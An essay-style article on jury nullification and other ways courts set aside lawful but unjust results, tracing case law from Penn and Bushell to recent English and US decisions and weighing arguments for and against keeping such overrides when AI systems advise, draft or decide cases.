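# Human override of unjust outcomes in AI-assisted courts, including jury nullification

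## Jury nullification and the other ways courts set aside unjust results

Jury nullification occurs when a jury acquits a defendant it believes is guilty under the law because it thinks a conviction would be unjust. In a famous early case, two Quakers, William Penn and William Mead, stood trial in London in 1670 for preaching to an unlawful assembly in Gracechurch Street. At first, the jurors would say only that Penn was guilty of speaking in the street. The court rejected that answer and locked them up for two nights without food, after which they found both men not guilty. The court then fined each juror forty marks and ordered all twelve to prison until they paid.

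In an override, someone with authority replaces the result that the law, or an AI system, would give. Jury nullification is the starkest kind, and judges, prosecutors and heads of state have other kinds. All of these developed in courts where people made every decision. AI systems now take part in adjudication, which is deciding a legal dispute or criminal charge by applying law to facts. Whether the overrides can survive that change depends a good deal on how each one works.

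### Error and injustice

Jury nullification addresses results that are lawful but unjust. In these cases, the court applies the law correctly to true facts, and the result is still morally wrong. For example, someone who helped a runaway slave escape in the United States before the Civil War had broken the fugitive slave laws, and a fair trial with honest witnesses would have proved it. Such cases differ from errors of law, as when a judge misreads a statute, and errors of fact, as when a jury believes a mistaken witness.

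Appeals mainly correct errors, so they offer little to a person whose only grievance is that the law, correctly applied, treats them unjustly. In *Rosemary Webster & Ors v The King* (2026), five climate protesters tried to get around this limit in England's Court of Appeal. They had smashed windows belonging to the bank JP Morgan in full view of cameras, at a cost of more than £200,000. Their defence was that they had believed the bank's shareholders would consent. Posters near the court said that jurors had a right to acquit on conscience, and the trial judge told the jury that the posters misstated the law. After being convicted, the protesters argued that this direction had deprived them of a possible acquittal. The appeal judges found it very hard to see how the "speculative loss of a chance of a perverse acquittal" could make a conviction unsafe.

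"Perverse acquittal" is the English term for a verdict of not guilty where the law, applied to undisputed facts, should produce a conviction. The Court of Appeal said it would be wrong to call a verdict perverse if the jurors might have doubted some part of the evidence, even if the doubt seems far-fetched to other people. An outsider can therefore seldom be sure that a particular acquittal was nullification.

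### What makes nullification possible

Juries' power to nullify comes from several rules acting together rather than from any statute. A US appeals decision, the Second Circuit's *United States v. Thomas* (1997), sets out most of those rules.

A criminal jury gives a general verdict of guilty or not guilty, without reasons. The verdict combines the jurors' findings of fact with their application of the law, so nobody can identify the step at which they departed from the law. A judge who could make them answer a list of factual questions could work out the legal result from the answers. When the government prosecuted the paediatrician Benjamin Spock for conspiring to help men avoid the Vietnam draft, the trial judge put ten yes-or-no questions to the jury, and a federal appeals court overturned the conviction for that reason.

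A judge also may not direct a jury to convict, however strong the evidence. The House of Lords settled this for England in R v Wang in 2005. The judge may explain the law and hint quite strongly at the answer, but must leave the verdict to the jury. A judge can, however, order an acquittal where the evidence is too weak to support a conviction. The Court of Appeal noted in Webster that the freedom to return a perverse verdict does not extend to perverse convictions. Nullification can therefore only favour the person accused or affected.

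In the United States, the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to try a person again for an offence after an acquittal. Courts there let an acquittal stand even when the same jury contradicted itself by convicting the defendant on a related charge. This bar on retrial is weaker in Canada, where prosecutors can appeal against an acquittal on a point of law. Canadian juries repeatedly acquitted Henry Morgentaler, a doctor who openly ran an abortion clinic in breach of the criminal code, and prosecutors appealed. The dispute ended only in 1988, when the country's Supreme Court struck down the abortion law.

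Jurors are also immune from punishment for their verdicts, a rule that goes back to the Penn and Mead trial. The immunity does not cover everything a juror does before the verdict. Since 2015 it has been an offence in English law for a juror to behave in a way that shows an intention to try the case on something other than the evidence. Voting to acquit does not count as such behaviour, and the Court of Appeal said a judge who told jurors otherwise would be misdirecting them.

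Jurors deliberate in secret. The Second Circuit said the main purpose of secrecy is to let jurors debate freely, and accepted that it also allows nullification. Laura Kriho, a Colorado juror, held out alone in a drug trial in about 1996, and a court found her in contempt for concealing her views and looking up the likely sentence. The case against her ended after four years, once another court ruled that prosecutors could not use what she said in the jury room.

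These rules reinforce one another. Immunity would protect jurors less if they had to explain their verdicts, and an unexplained verdict would have less effect if the state could call a new jury. A judge who has to publish reasons lacks most of these protections.

### The case law from Bushell to Thomas

Four of Penn's jurors refused to pay their fines, according to *Jurors v. Judges in Later Stuart England* (1986). One of them, Edward Bushell, asked the Court of Common Pleas for a writ of habeas corpus, an order that makes a jailer justify holding a prisoner. The sheriffs answered that the jurors had acquitted against full and manifest evidence and against the court's direction on the law.

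In *Case of the Imprisonment of Edward Bushell* (1670), Chief Justice Vaughan rejected both grounds. He reasoned that two honest people can draw opposite conclusions from the same testimony, as lawyers do from the same case and believers from the same text of scripture. A juror who acquits does wrong only if he himself knows the evidence is plain and goes against it. A judge can properly direct a jury on the law only hypothetically, by telling jurors which side they must find for if they find certain facts. If a judge decided the facts himself and ordered the matching verdict on pain of a fine, the jury would be "a troublesome delay, great charge, and of no use".

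Vaughan was defending jurors' freedom to judge the facts, and his argument did not extend to ignoring a law they dislike. Later generations read a broader right into the case. A plaque at the Old Bailey, which the High Court judge Saini (2024) quoted in *HM Solicitor General v Trudi Ann Warner*, credits it with establishing "the right of juries to give their verdict according to their convictions". The Court of Appeal now prefers to read the case as giving jurors immunity from punishment, a narrower reading that fits Vaughan's text better. The ruling may also have been less principled than the plaque implies. The barristers' chambers 6KBW notes that people at the time attributed it partly to political expediency.

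Colonial juries used the protection, whatever Vaughan meant. In 1735 a New York jury acquitted John Peter Zenger, publisher of the *New York Weekly Journal*, of criminal libel for printing attacks on the colonial government. As the judges understood the law, the jury had little to decide beyond whether Zenger had published the words, which he plainly had.

For some decades after independence, many Americans considered jury nullification a right. According to the D.C. Circuit in *United States v. Dougherty* (1972), John Adams, Alexander Hamilton and several prominent judges thought jurors should judge law as well as fact. Chief Justice John Jay told a jury as much in 1794. Opinion then moved the other way. Americans had distrusted judges whom a king could appoint and remove, but they had less reason to distrust their own. People also began to argue that, under an elected government, those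 who disliked a law should change it by voting. Justice Joseph Story ruled in 1835 that jurors must accept the law from the court, and the federal circuit court in Massachusetts ruled the same way in *United States v. Morris* (1851). The jury in *Morris* still acquitted the defendant, a Boston lawyer accused of helping a fugitive slave escape.

In 1895, the Supreme Court settled whether jurors in federal courts have a right to decide the law for themselves. Herman Sparf and Hans Hansen, seamen on the bark *Hesper*, had been tried together for a murder at sea, and the judge had told the jury that nothing in the evidence would support the lesser verdict of manslaughter. In *Sparf & Hansen v. U S*, Justice Harlan held for the majority that jurors have a duty to take the law from the court and apply it to the facts as they find them. Justice Gray, dissenting, thought that a question of life or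 death had not gone to the jury as the Constitution required. The ruling rejected the claimed right but left the general verdict and the finality of acquittals in place, so jurors could still acquit against the judge's instructions on the law.

Protest trials during the Vietnam War revived the issue. In United States v. Moylan (1969), the defendants had taken about 378 files from a draft board in Catonsville, Maryland, and burned them with homemade napalm. They asked for an instruction telling the jury that it could acquit them regardless of the law. The federal appeals court called the jury's power to do so undisputed but refused the instruction because nobody could check whether jurors were following conscience or prejudice. Three years later, the D.C. Circuit refused the same request from protesters who had broken into the offices of Dow Chemical, though it gave them a new trial because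 the trial judge had not let them represent themselves.

In United States v. Thomas (1997), the Second Circuit considered when a judge may remove a juror for intending to nullify. During deliberations in a drug trial, several jurors complained about Juror No. 5. The judge concluded that he believed the defendants had a right to deal drugs, and removed him. The remaining jurors convicted. The Second Circuit agreed that intending to nullify breaks the juror's oath and justifies removal, but it set a standard of proof that judges can seldom meet. Under that standard, a juror must stay if the record leaves any possibility that his position comes from his view of the evidence. The court threw out the convictions because Juror No. 5 had told the judge that he wanted "substantive evidence", and some of the other jurors confirmed that he argued in those terms.

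A year earlier, a Florida-area appeals court had decided a similar case differently. It upheld a judge's removal of a juror who had written to him that her religious beliefs would not let her live with a guilty verdict, because she thought a cleverer person had led the defendants into the crime. A juror can therefore be removed for explaining her conscience in writing, though she is very hard to remove if she speaks only of the evidence. The standard does not protect a juror whose bias comes from outside the jury room, as the Second Circuit held in *United States v. Spruill* (2015).

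The judges in Thomas did not regard this protection as good in itself. They cited Zenger and the fugitive slave acquittals, but also the 1955 acquittal of the men who murdered Emmett Till, a black fourteen-year-old, in Mississippi. They tolerated some nullification in order to keep jury deliberations secret.

### A power that judges will not mention

In both American and English courts, then, jurors can nullify, but nobody in the courtroom may tell them so. The usual explanation is that jurors have the power to nullify but not the right. They have the power because nobody can undo an acquittal. If they also had the right, courts would have to let lawyers argue for nullification and could not remove a juror who intended to nullify.

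The fullest defence of not telling jurors that they can nullify is in Dougherty. Judge Harold Leventhal, writing for the D.C. Circuit, compared the law to a speed limit. Where the limit is 60 miles an hour, people drive at 70 or 75 and the police let them, but they would drive faster still if the limit were replaced with an invitation to drive as fast as seems appropriate. He argued that jurors already learn of their freedom from history, films and conversation, and even from their instructions, since the judge says they must acquit if they have a reasonable doubt but never explicitly says they must convict. He also argued that jurors who have to think of nullification themselves, and defy the judge to use it, will keep it for cases they feel strongly about.

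Leventhal also considered the burden on jurors. A juror who convicts under instruction can tell the neighbours that the law required it. If the judge tells jurors that they may remake the rule, each of them becomes responsible for the rule as well as the verdict. A federal jury must also be unanimous, and twelve people who agree on what happened may never agree on what the law ought to be.

Chief Judge David Bazelon dissented on this point and called the silence a "deliberate lack of candor". He thought the majority had misjudged jurors, because prejudiced jurors will ignore the law without being invited to, while conscientious jurors are the most likely to obey an instruction to apply it strictly. He added that he and the majority were both guessing, because nobody had data on how jurors would react.

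The majority's claim that jurors already know about their power is somewhat at odds with its claim that telling them would change a great deal. Leventhal would answer that permission from a judge is different from common knowledge. That is plausible, but it is a claim about behaviour and needs evidence of the kind Bazelon found missing.

Telling jurors that nullification doesn't exist goes further than not mentioning it. In a 1988 federal case, United States v. Krzyske, jurors asked about nullification, and the judge told them there was no such thing as valid jury nullification. They convicted. The appeal judges agreed that the statement was untrue but let the conviction stand. In 2017 a different federal appeals court ruled that judges should not use those words, because jurors might take them to mean that an acquittal based on conscience would have no effect.

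The arrangement came under pressure in England in March 2023, when Trudi Warner, a retired social worker, stood outside a London court with a placard telling jurors that they had an absolute right to acquit according to conscience. The government sought to prosecute her for contempt, but Mr Justice Saini refused permission. He considered jury equity, as English lawyers call nullification, an established principle of law. Participants in a trial may not mention it to the jury, and he thought this restriction was how the common law reconciled the principle with the juror's oath to give a true verdict according to the evidence, but Warner was not a participant.

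In Webster, the Court of Appeal rejected the view that jurors have a right to acquit on conscience. If they had that right, every judge who tells them to follow the law would be misdirecting them. Keeping quiet about the right, the court wrote, "does not resolve this tension, it hides it". The criticism is fair, but the court did not resolve the tension either. It confirmed that a judge cannot order a conviction and that nobody can punish a juror for acquitting. In 2001, a review of the criminal courts had proposed a statute declaring that juries have no right to acquit in defiance of the law, but Parliament did not adopt the proposal.

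The rule of silence binds lawyers too, and enforcing it has proved awkward. In December 2025 the judge in a trial of six people over an incident at a factory of the arms company Elbit Systems forbade counsel to tell the jury about jury equity or invite them to apply it. He later thought that one barrister, Rajiv Menon, might have broken that order in his closing speech, and referred him to the High Court for contempt. In May 2026 the Court of Appeal ruled that the High Court could not hear the allegation unless the Attorney General brought it, and sent the matter back to the trial judge (ObiterJ, 2026, *In the matter of contempt proceedings against Rajiv Menon KC*).

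### Other overrides

Juries are not alone in being able to replace the result that the law would give. The table puts nullification beside the main alternatives.

| Override | Who holds it | Whom it can favour |
|---|---|---|
| Jury nullification | The trial jury | Only the accused |
| Equitable discretion | A judge | Either side |
| Decision not to charge | A prosecutor | Only the suspect |
| Clemency | A president or governor, or a monarch on ministers' advice | Only the convicted person |
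| Setting aside a civil verdict | The trial judge | Either side |

Equity means correcting a general rule in a particular case that the rule handles badly. In England a separate court, the Chancery, once did this for people the ordinary courts could not help. In most common law countries, the same judges now handle both law and equity. For instance, a judge may refuse to enforce a contract strictly where doing so would cause great hardship. One party usually loses what the other gains from equity, and the judge has to give reasons that a higher court can review.

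A prosecutor can decline to charge before any court has seen the case, and the public may never hear of it. Clemency usually comes after conviction. Jimmy Carter used it on a large scale in 1977, when he pardoned the men who had evaded the Vietnam draft. Even so, prosecutors and presidents hold known offices and can be held to account for how they use them, whereas jurors "melt anonymously in the community from which they came", in a phrase of Judge Learned Hand's that the Second Circuit quoted.

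An American judge may set aside a civil verdict that no reasonable jury could have reached on the evidence. This power belongs on the list with a reservation, because it usually restores the result that the law requires. If a civil jury departs from the law out of sympathy, the judge can set aside its verdict the same day. In a criminal trial, the judge may set aside a conviction in a similar way, but never an acquittal.

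### Three roles for AI

How much an AI system disrupts the ways courts set aside unjust results depends on whether it advises the judge, drafts the judgment or decides the case. An advisory system gives a judge a recommendation, an analysis or a risk score, which is a statistical estimate of whether a defendant will miss court or reoffend. Judges in many American courts see one such score, the Public Safety Assessment, before they decide whether to release a defendant until trial. The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court in China has used a large language model (LLM) to draft judgments for its judges since 2024. An LLM is an AI system trained on text, and it can read case materials and write a decision with reasons. Arbitrus, which an American start-up put on the market in 2025, is meant to decide contract disputes in place of a human arbitrator.

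When an AI system advises a judge or drafts a decision, the adjudication is AI-assisted because a person still decides, and every override remains formally available. The judge can release a defendant with a bad score or reject the draft, but might not use that authority. When the system itself decides, the adjudication is automated, even if a person can review the result later. An override then exists only if the rules authorize someone to replace the system's decision, or if its builders have given it some way to depart from the law on its own.

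## The view that the law should be applied consistently, without a power to override

A court that handed its decisions to an automated system might no longer be able to depart from the law, and some people would welcome that. They accept that the law, correctly applied, sometimes produces an unjust result, but they think the remedy is to change the law for everyone, because a judge or jury that waives it for one person leaves it in force against others.

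In law, formalism means deciding cases by legal rules and precedent alone, whatever the consequences. Few people defend it without exceptions. The majority in Sparf denied that jurors have a right to disregard the law but left their acquittals final, and the behavioural scientists who want more consistent decisions mostly recommend algorithms as advisers. Together, though, their arguments make a serious case against keeping overrides at all.

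### Equal treatment and predictability

Suppose two people commit the same offence in the same way, and their juries both believe the evidence. One jury convicts, but the other acquits because it thinks the law is too harsh. The convicted defendant can fairly ask why she is in prison while the other is at home, when only their juries differed. Both deserved acquittal if the law is unjust and conviction if it is just.

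Consistency also lets people foresee how a court will treat them. Tasioulas's *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* builds on eight principles that the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought the law should meet. Laws must be general and clear, for instance, and people must be able to learn them in advance. The eighth, congruence, requires officials to decide by the law they have announced, so that people who plan around it can rely on courts to apply it.

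Predictability is a weaker argument against jury nullification than equal treatment is. Nullification can only favour the accused, so it never sends anyone who obeyed the law to prison. It can still disappoint people who relied on the law to protect them, such as the owner of a smashed window. Equitable discretion upsets plans more directly, because a judge who relieves one party usually imposes a loss on the other.

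### The argument from noise

The complaint about unequal treatment now has a statistical version. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) describe two judges in one courthouse who give different sentences for the same crime, and a judge who decides differently on a Monday and a Wednesday. They call such unwanted variation noise, and distinguish it from bias, which pushes decisions in one direction. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the book, retells their illustration, in which a player tries to mark off five ten-second laps on a stopwatch without looking. The scatter in the lap times is noise, while a tendency to run short on average is bias.

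In *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023), Sunstein traces noise in courts and benefit hearings to several sources. Some judges are stricter than others overall. Judges also differ by type of case, so one may be reluctant to award disability benefits for depression but not for chronic pain, while another is the reverse. Mood matters too, and the same judge may be harsher when tired. In one study of American asylum cases, approval rates ranged from 5 to 88 per cent depending on the judge. Kahneman told the bank UBS that defendants face "an intolerable lottery". The American criminal law blog Simple Justice pointed out in *The Sound of Uniqueness* (2021) that having lenient judges to balance the harsh ones doesn't help the person who draws a harsh one.

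According to this view, every override makes outcomes depend more on chance. Whether a defendant escapes an unjust law depends on which twelve people are on the jury, and perhaps on whether any of them has heard of nullification.

Sunstein (2022) argues in *Governing by Algorithm* that algorithms prevent unequal treatment by eliminating noise. In a passage that Tasioulas quotes, an asylum applicant would get the same answer "whether it is Monday or Wednesday or January or June". Algorithms may also make decisions better. *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023) reports that especially strict bail judges are not strict only with the riskiest defendants. If they were, they could prevent as much crime while jailing fewer than half as many people.

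Sunstein concedes that an algorithm can be biased and can make big mistakes every time. Defining noise as *unwanted* variation also raises a difficulty, because someone has to decide what is unwanted. *Shutting Out Noise* argues that it is not obvious why a lenient judge should count as noisy and an average one should not.

Tasioulas objects that departing from a rule does not in itself add noise. If every judge would spare a driver who broke the speed limit to get a dying passenger to hospital, sparing that driver treats like cases alike. Departures add noise only when they are not based on good reasons. The argument from noise therefore depends on evidence about how people use their overrides.

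Some AI systems are also more consistent than others. A fixed formula, such as a simple risk score, gives the same output for the same input. An LLM normally chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Its operators can remove most of that randomness, but a small change in how a lawyer words the facts may still change the answer.

### Who should change the law

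The U.S. Supreme Court warned in Sparf that jurors with a right to disregard the judge's account of the law would "become a law unto themselves". Justice Harlan's majority opinion also argued that defendants would lose a protection, because a court could hardly set aside a conviction for being contrary to law if jurors decided what the law was. It added that after a successful appeal, the jury at the retrial could reject what the Supreme Court had just decided.

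Harlan also borrowed an argument from Justice Curtis, who gave the 1851 ruling in Morris. Curtis saw little danger that judges would distort the law to reach unjust results, because they have to publish their reasons and can be impeached. "To enforce popular laws is easy," he wrote. He thought judges would do better than jurors in the harder cases, when an unpopular cause is just or when one district dislikes a law that the country has passed.

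The same reasoning favours correcting bad laws through legislatures. Legislators vote in public, and voters can remove them. Repeal also helps people whom nullification does not, including those who obey a bad law and so never stand trial.

In *You Have This Superpower*, law professor Jonathan Turley (2026) objects to campaigns that encourage jury nullification in the United States. He wrote in October 2026, after a committee of the House of Representatives had begun investigating groups that reportedly train Washington residents to nullify. He considers such advocacy protected speech but wants both parties to denounce it. Jurors swear to follow the law and put aside prejudgment, so he argues that such campaigns effectively encourage them to lie under oath. He warns that if the wider effort to take control of the courts succeeds, justice will become "merely an extension of politics".

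The charge of dishonesty is hard to answer, although the courts are partly responsible because they remove jurors who admit that they intend to nullify, which rewards those who keep quiet. The charge of politics applies better to an organised campaign than to jurors who hear a case with open minds and then cannot bring themselves to convict. A week after Turley's column, Fox (2026) defended the local jury in *The Conscience of the Courtroom* as a safeguard against prosecutors who abuse their power.

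The democratic argument has a weakness, because repeal is a fair remedy only for people who have some way to obtain it and can wait without serious harm. In Curtis's own case, Morris, the defendant had allegedly helped a fugitive slave. The people whom the fugitive slave laws harmed most could not vote, and Congress did not repeal those laws until 1864.

### Kant's doubt about equity and mercy

A philosophical version of this view holds that judges have no proper basis for correcting the law, even when they can see that it is unfair. In *The Science of Right*, Kant imagines a servant who agrees to work for a year at a fixed wage, but the coinage loses value before the wage is due. Kant grants that the servant has a grievance, and repeats the old saying that the strictest right is the greatest wrong. He argues that a judge still cannot award more, because the contract does not address the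 loss of value and gives no definite basis for a larger sum. The servant can appeal only to the employer's conscience. Kant calls equity "a dumb goddess" and considers a court of equity a contradiction.

Madden (2025) explains in *Equity in Kantian Morality* why the missing measure matters so much to Kant. A court order is a form of coercion, and a court that coerces without a definite basis infringes the freedom of the person who has to pay. Some of the scholars Madden discusses move equity from the courts to the legislature, as formalists would. Alice Pinheiro Walla, for example, argues that Kant's account leaves room for welfare rights, which the state would enact through reform.

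Kant's argument works well against a judge who takes money from one party out of fairness to the other. It is much weaker against an acquittal, which takes money from nobody and requires no calculation. To oppose acquittals, Kant needs his separate objection to mercy. According to Tasioulas, Kant thought showing mercy to offenders was the highest injustice, apart from a narrow exception for offences against the sovereign, and Bentham and Hegel were broadly as sceptical. But that objection assumes the offender deserves the punishment, which a jury that nullifies usually denies.

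### What AI adds to the case

Until recently, nobody could make a whole court system consistent, because courts need many judges and judges differ. In 1973 the American judge Marvin Frankel called for impersonal rules that would bind judges as they bind everyone else. He also proposed "computers as an aid toward orderly thought in sentencing", according to passages from *Noise* that Heller reprints in *Impersonal Rules vs Discretion and Kadi Justice*. The economist Kling, reviewing *Noise* in 2021, concluded that reducing noise (inconsistency in judgments) means asking people to behave more like machines, and that computers are better at it.

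An AI system could apply one reading of the law to every case, and in experiments some models have followed the law more closely than judges do. Buckland, in *AI, Judges and Judgement*, reports that proponents expect such systems to adhere strictly to precedent and leave less room for a judge's personal preferences. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, whom Tasioulas discusses, would accept an AI judge if its opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions do, regardless of how the system reached them.

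Consistency would also make unjust results easier to see and count. A jury gives no reasons when it acquits, so legislators cannot tell whether the jurors rejected the law or doubted a witness. If a machine applied the law to everyone, each unjust result would stay on record with others like it. Suppose a drug law sent people to prison for carrying painkillers to a sick relative. Officials could count those people, then rerun their cases under a proposed amendment before the legislature voted on it. Sunstein similarly considers the number of errors. He might accept a system that pays benefits to a million deserving people and three undeserving ones, but not one that pays ten deserving people and a million undeserving ones.

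Court records would list results, however, without marking any of them as unjust. Somebody would have to notice the injustice, even though every decision would be correct by the system's own test. Legislators would then have to act, often for people with little political influence.

Consistency can also hide a mistake. Buckland imagines an asylum system that learns from past decisions by judges who were biased against applicants from Chad. It would repeat their bias in new cases, and later systems would learn from those cases. If a varied group of judges heard the cases instead, some Chadian applicants would at least get a fair hearing, and the disagreement among the judges might alert someone to the problem.

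People may also dislike the idea, despite the arguments in *Noise* and its successors. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) restates the case for algorithms but cites evidence that many people distrust them and would prefer a human to decide. Sunstein expects approval to rise if people see how often human judges err.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

*Noise* also distinguishes rules from standards. A speed limit of 65 miles an hour is a rule, and it leaves a judge little to decide once the speed is known. A duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard, and the judge has to work out what it requires. Rules reduce noise, while standards give power to whoever applies them. In the passages that Heller reprints, Kahneman and his co-authors would choose between them by comparing the cost of making decisions with the number and size of the mistakes. They do not think rules are always better. They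 add that algorithms "work as rules, not standards".

Aristotle thought equity existed for cases that a rule covers but its makers never imagined. As Madden explains, Aristotle wanted judges to apply the law as the legislator would have wanted in the actual circumstances.

In 1984 the US Congress passed a law to limit federal judges' discretion in sentencing. Many judges complained that the resulting guidelines stopped them from taking proper account of the individual case. *Noise* quotes law professor Kate Stith and federal judge José Cabranes, who thought that sentencing called for insight and equity rather than blindness. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. Three-quarters of federal judges preferred the advisory guidelines and only 3 per cent preferred the mandatory ones, although sentences then depended more on the judge. Simple Justice accepted that consistency was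 a reasonable aim, but called the guidelines horrible because they were formulaic.

Formalists can reply that lawmakers should write the exceptions into the rule. Tasioulas notes that a rule can provide for mercy, as when sentencing guidelines make repentance a ground for leniency. A clause linking wages to prices would have protected Kant's servant. If AI systems decided the cases, an amended rule could take effect in every court on the same day.

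Writing exceptions into the law works well for hard cases of a familiar kind, but the first person in a new kind of case suffers the result before anyone thinks of the exception. A legislature can apply the exception retroactively, but it cannot give back time already spent in prison. Each exception is also a rule with unforeseen cases of its own, and a long list of exceptions is hard for ordinary people to follow, which makes the law less predictable. A drafter could avoid the list by adding one general exception for plainly unjust results, but that exception would be a standard rather than a rule, and it would restore the power to override.

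LLMs complicate the choice because they can apply standards as well as rules. A legislature could enact the general exception for unjust outcomes and have a single system apply it in every case. This would keep much of the consistency but give up formalism, since the system would be judging what is unjust.

Written exceptions don't help when lawmakers foresaw the result and wanted it. Congress meant the fugitive slave laws to punish people who helped slaves escape, so those prosecutions did not expose a gap in the rule. A consistent formalist on one of those juries would have had to convict and then campaign for repeal.

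## The view that only people may refuse to apply the law

A juror refuses to apply the law by acquitting someone who hid a runaway slave, instead of convicting them and then campaigning for repeal. Several legal scholars have argued that people should continue to do the judging, and keep the authority to refuse, however good AI systems become.

Some critics who hold this view object to a machine's performance, because they expect it to convict people whom a good jury would spare. Some object to its standing, meaning its right to decide someone's case at all. A critic who would accept an AI juror that voted exactly as a good human juror would in every trial, including those in which the human would nullify, objects only to performance, and tests could in principle settle the matter. Test results could not answer a critic who would still reject that juror for lack of standing.

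### Role-reversibility

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that people who judge others should be vulnerable to judgment themselves. They call this role-reversibility, because a juror might one day stand trial and a defendant might one day sit on a jury. They think it gives judgment a sense of "there but for the grace of god". Because citizens judge one another, a verdict is something they do to themselves as a self-governing people. A defendant could never swap places with a machine, because a machine has no liberty to lose.

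Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) use the criminal jury as their main example in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*. They don't claim that juries first arose because of role-reversibility, but they think it explains some of the jury's core features and is among the best reasons to keep juries. They describe this reason as deontic, meaning that it rests on what people owe one another and not on results, so it would still apply if machines became better judges by every measure of results. They would accept robot jurors once there are robot defendants.

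Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) gives the best reply in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, arguing that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves other ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends without it. For instance, a human judge who stood above the law might be tempted to treat people harshly, and being subject to the law restrains him. A machine with no interests of its own may not need that restraint. If so, role-reversibility is a safeguard against human failings, and a court without human judges could do without it. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would have to answer that shared vulnerability matters even when it doesn't change the verdict, which is hard to prove or disprove.

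*Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) defends automation on the basis of similar ideals of freedom and equality. It draws on theories in which people are free and equal when nobody dominates them. Officials with discretion have power over everyone who depends on their goodwill, so an automated system that removes the discretion can make those people freer. The same reasoning counts against nullification, because a defendant whose only hope is the jurors' goodwill is in their power even if they acquit. But whoever writes the automated system's rules also has power over defendants.

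Roles are also less reversible in practice than in theory. A white juror in Boston in 1851 could imagine standing trial for helping a fugitive slave, but he had no reason to fear slavery himself. Identifying with the accused can also lead to terrible acquittals. The white men who acquitted Emmett Till's killers could imagine themselves in the defendants' place far more easily than in Till's.

### Responsibility and doubt

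In the film *Mercy*, released in January 2026, a police officer accused of murdering his wife has 90 minutes to lower an AI judge's "guilt score" from 97.5 to 92 per cent. If he fails, the system executes him. Chakravarti, a professor of government who studies juries, uses the film in *AI is showing up in court cases* to argue that such a score leaves out what jurors go through before they convict.

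She starts from the risk that a guilty verdict will inflict pain on an innocent person. Somebody should take responsibility for that risk, and she thinks people can do so only if they feel its weight and work through their doubts. An AI system measures how much uncertainty there is, but jurors must also consider the kind of uncertainty, because one doubt may call for more discussion while another means the evidence is too weak.

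Chakravarti supports this with the legal scholar James Whitman's history of reasonable doubt. Whitman traces the idea to the Middle Ages, when Christian jurors were afraid to judge and punish because they believed those tasks belonged to God. By the 1700s courts had put the phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt" into the law to acknowledge jurors' hesitation. Requiring a unanimous verdict also helped, because it let twelve people share the moral burden.

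Part of Chakravarti's argument is about performance. She says that AI systems cannot weigh different outcomes in the light of experience or shared ideals, but that may turn out to be false. An LLM can already flag a piece of evidence as doubtful and give reasons. *Law School Runs Mock Trial Before Jury Of AI Chatbots*, in Above the Law, describes a trial in which three chatbots served as the jury. Her deeper claim is about standing. Even if the machine's verdict were correct, nobody in the courtroom would have taken on the burden of punishing.

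Nobody seems to have replied to her directly, but Tasioulas considers an objection that applies to her argument. The objection is that people are responsible for what an AI system does because they choose to adopt it, select its training data and decide how to use its output. He accepts this but thinks their responsibility is different from a judge's. A system's designers answer in a general way to everyone it affects, often for decisions they did not foresee, while a judge takes personal responsibility for a single decision about one person.

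That answer suits judges better than juries. Jurors do not have to explain or answer for their verdicts, and because they must agree unanimously, each bears only a small share of the responsibility. Trial rules also bar them from looking up the likely sentence, which spares them some of the weight of the decision. As Judge Leventhal noted, jurors who convict can also say that the law required it.

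A juror who nullifies has no such excuse, because the law required her to convict and the decision to acquit is entirely hers. Chakravarti's argument is therefore stronger for nullification than for ordinary verdicts, although she applies it to guilty verdicts. She does not show that the weight of the decision makes jurors more likely to nullify in the right cases, and some will feel it deeply and convict anyway.

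### Equity, mercy and discretion

Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, has said that many people see AI as "fixed and remorseless, an infernal machine". They fear that it would apply a rule rigidly where a judge would bend it to avoid injustice, and that it would not respond to a plea for compassion. Tasioulas, who quotes him, has argued in several articles that equity and mercy should have a strong role in judging. He accepts that bending a rule conflicts with the rule of law, but thinks it can still be right overall.

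This account could allow a machine to refuse to apply a rule. If reasons determine when a judge should depart from a rule, a system that reliably identified those reasons would depart in the right cases. The complaint that current systems cannot do so is about how well they perform.

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez go further and argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. According to UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Brennan-Marquez gave a lecture in February 2026 in which he distinguished justice, which concerns what people deserve, from mercy, which is by definition undeserved and which legal rules cannot fully explain. Even if machines can help produce more consistent or just outcomes, he expects mercy to be far harder to automate.

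The distinction between mercy and justice gives a stronger reason to reserve clemency for people than to reserve nullification for them. A governor who pardons a guilty prisoner may be giving him something he does not deserve. Jurors who acquit a woman charged with sheltering a runaway slave think she deserves no punishment, so by Brennan-Marquez's definition they are doing justice, and he leaves open that machines can help with justice. Mercy that no rule can explain is also open to the objection about noise, because two equally guilty people may receive very different amounts of it.

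Simon (2026), in *Navigating the Tension Between the Rule of Law and Judicial Discretion*, would keep human trial judges. Many disputes have no single correct legal answer, so judges must use discretion, and he accepts that their identity, experiences and values influence how they use it. He also grants that robots might decide all relevantly similar cases alike if someone could remove their improper biases, though he stresses the "might". But he thinks that without human judges, courts would lose procedural justice, the gradual development of the law, and practical and equitable solutions to disputes, which he considers necessary for people to accept a legal system.

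Simon is defending discretion that the law allows. A judge who chooses the lighter of two permitted sentences is not overriding the law, so Simon's argument does not establish that anyone may refuse to apply a clear law. Most of the benefits he lists also depend on how well the judge performs, and on that measure machines should be compared with the judges courts actually have. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia point out in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022) that some human judges are much more responsive and compassionate than others. A machine that falls short of an ideal judge may still do better than many real ones.

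### Decisions without reasons

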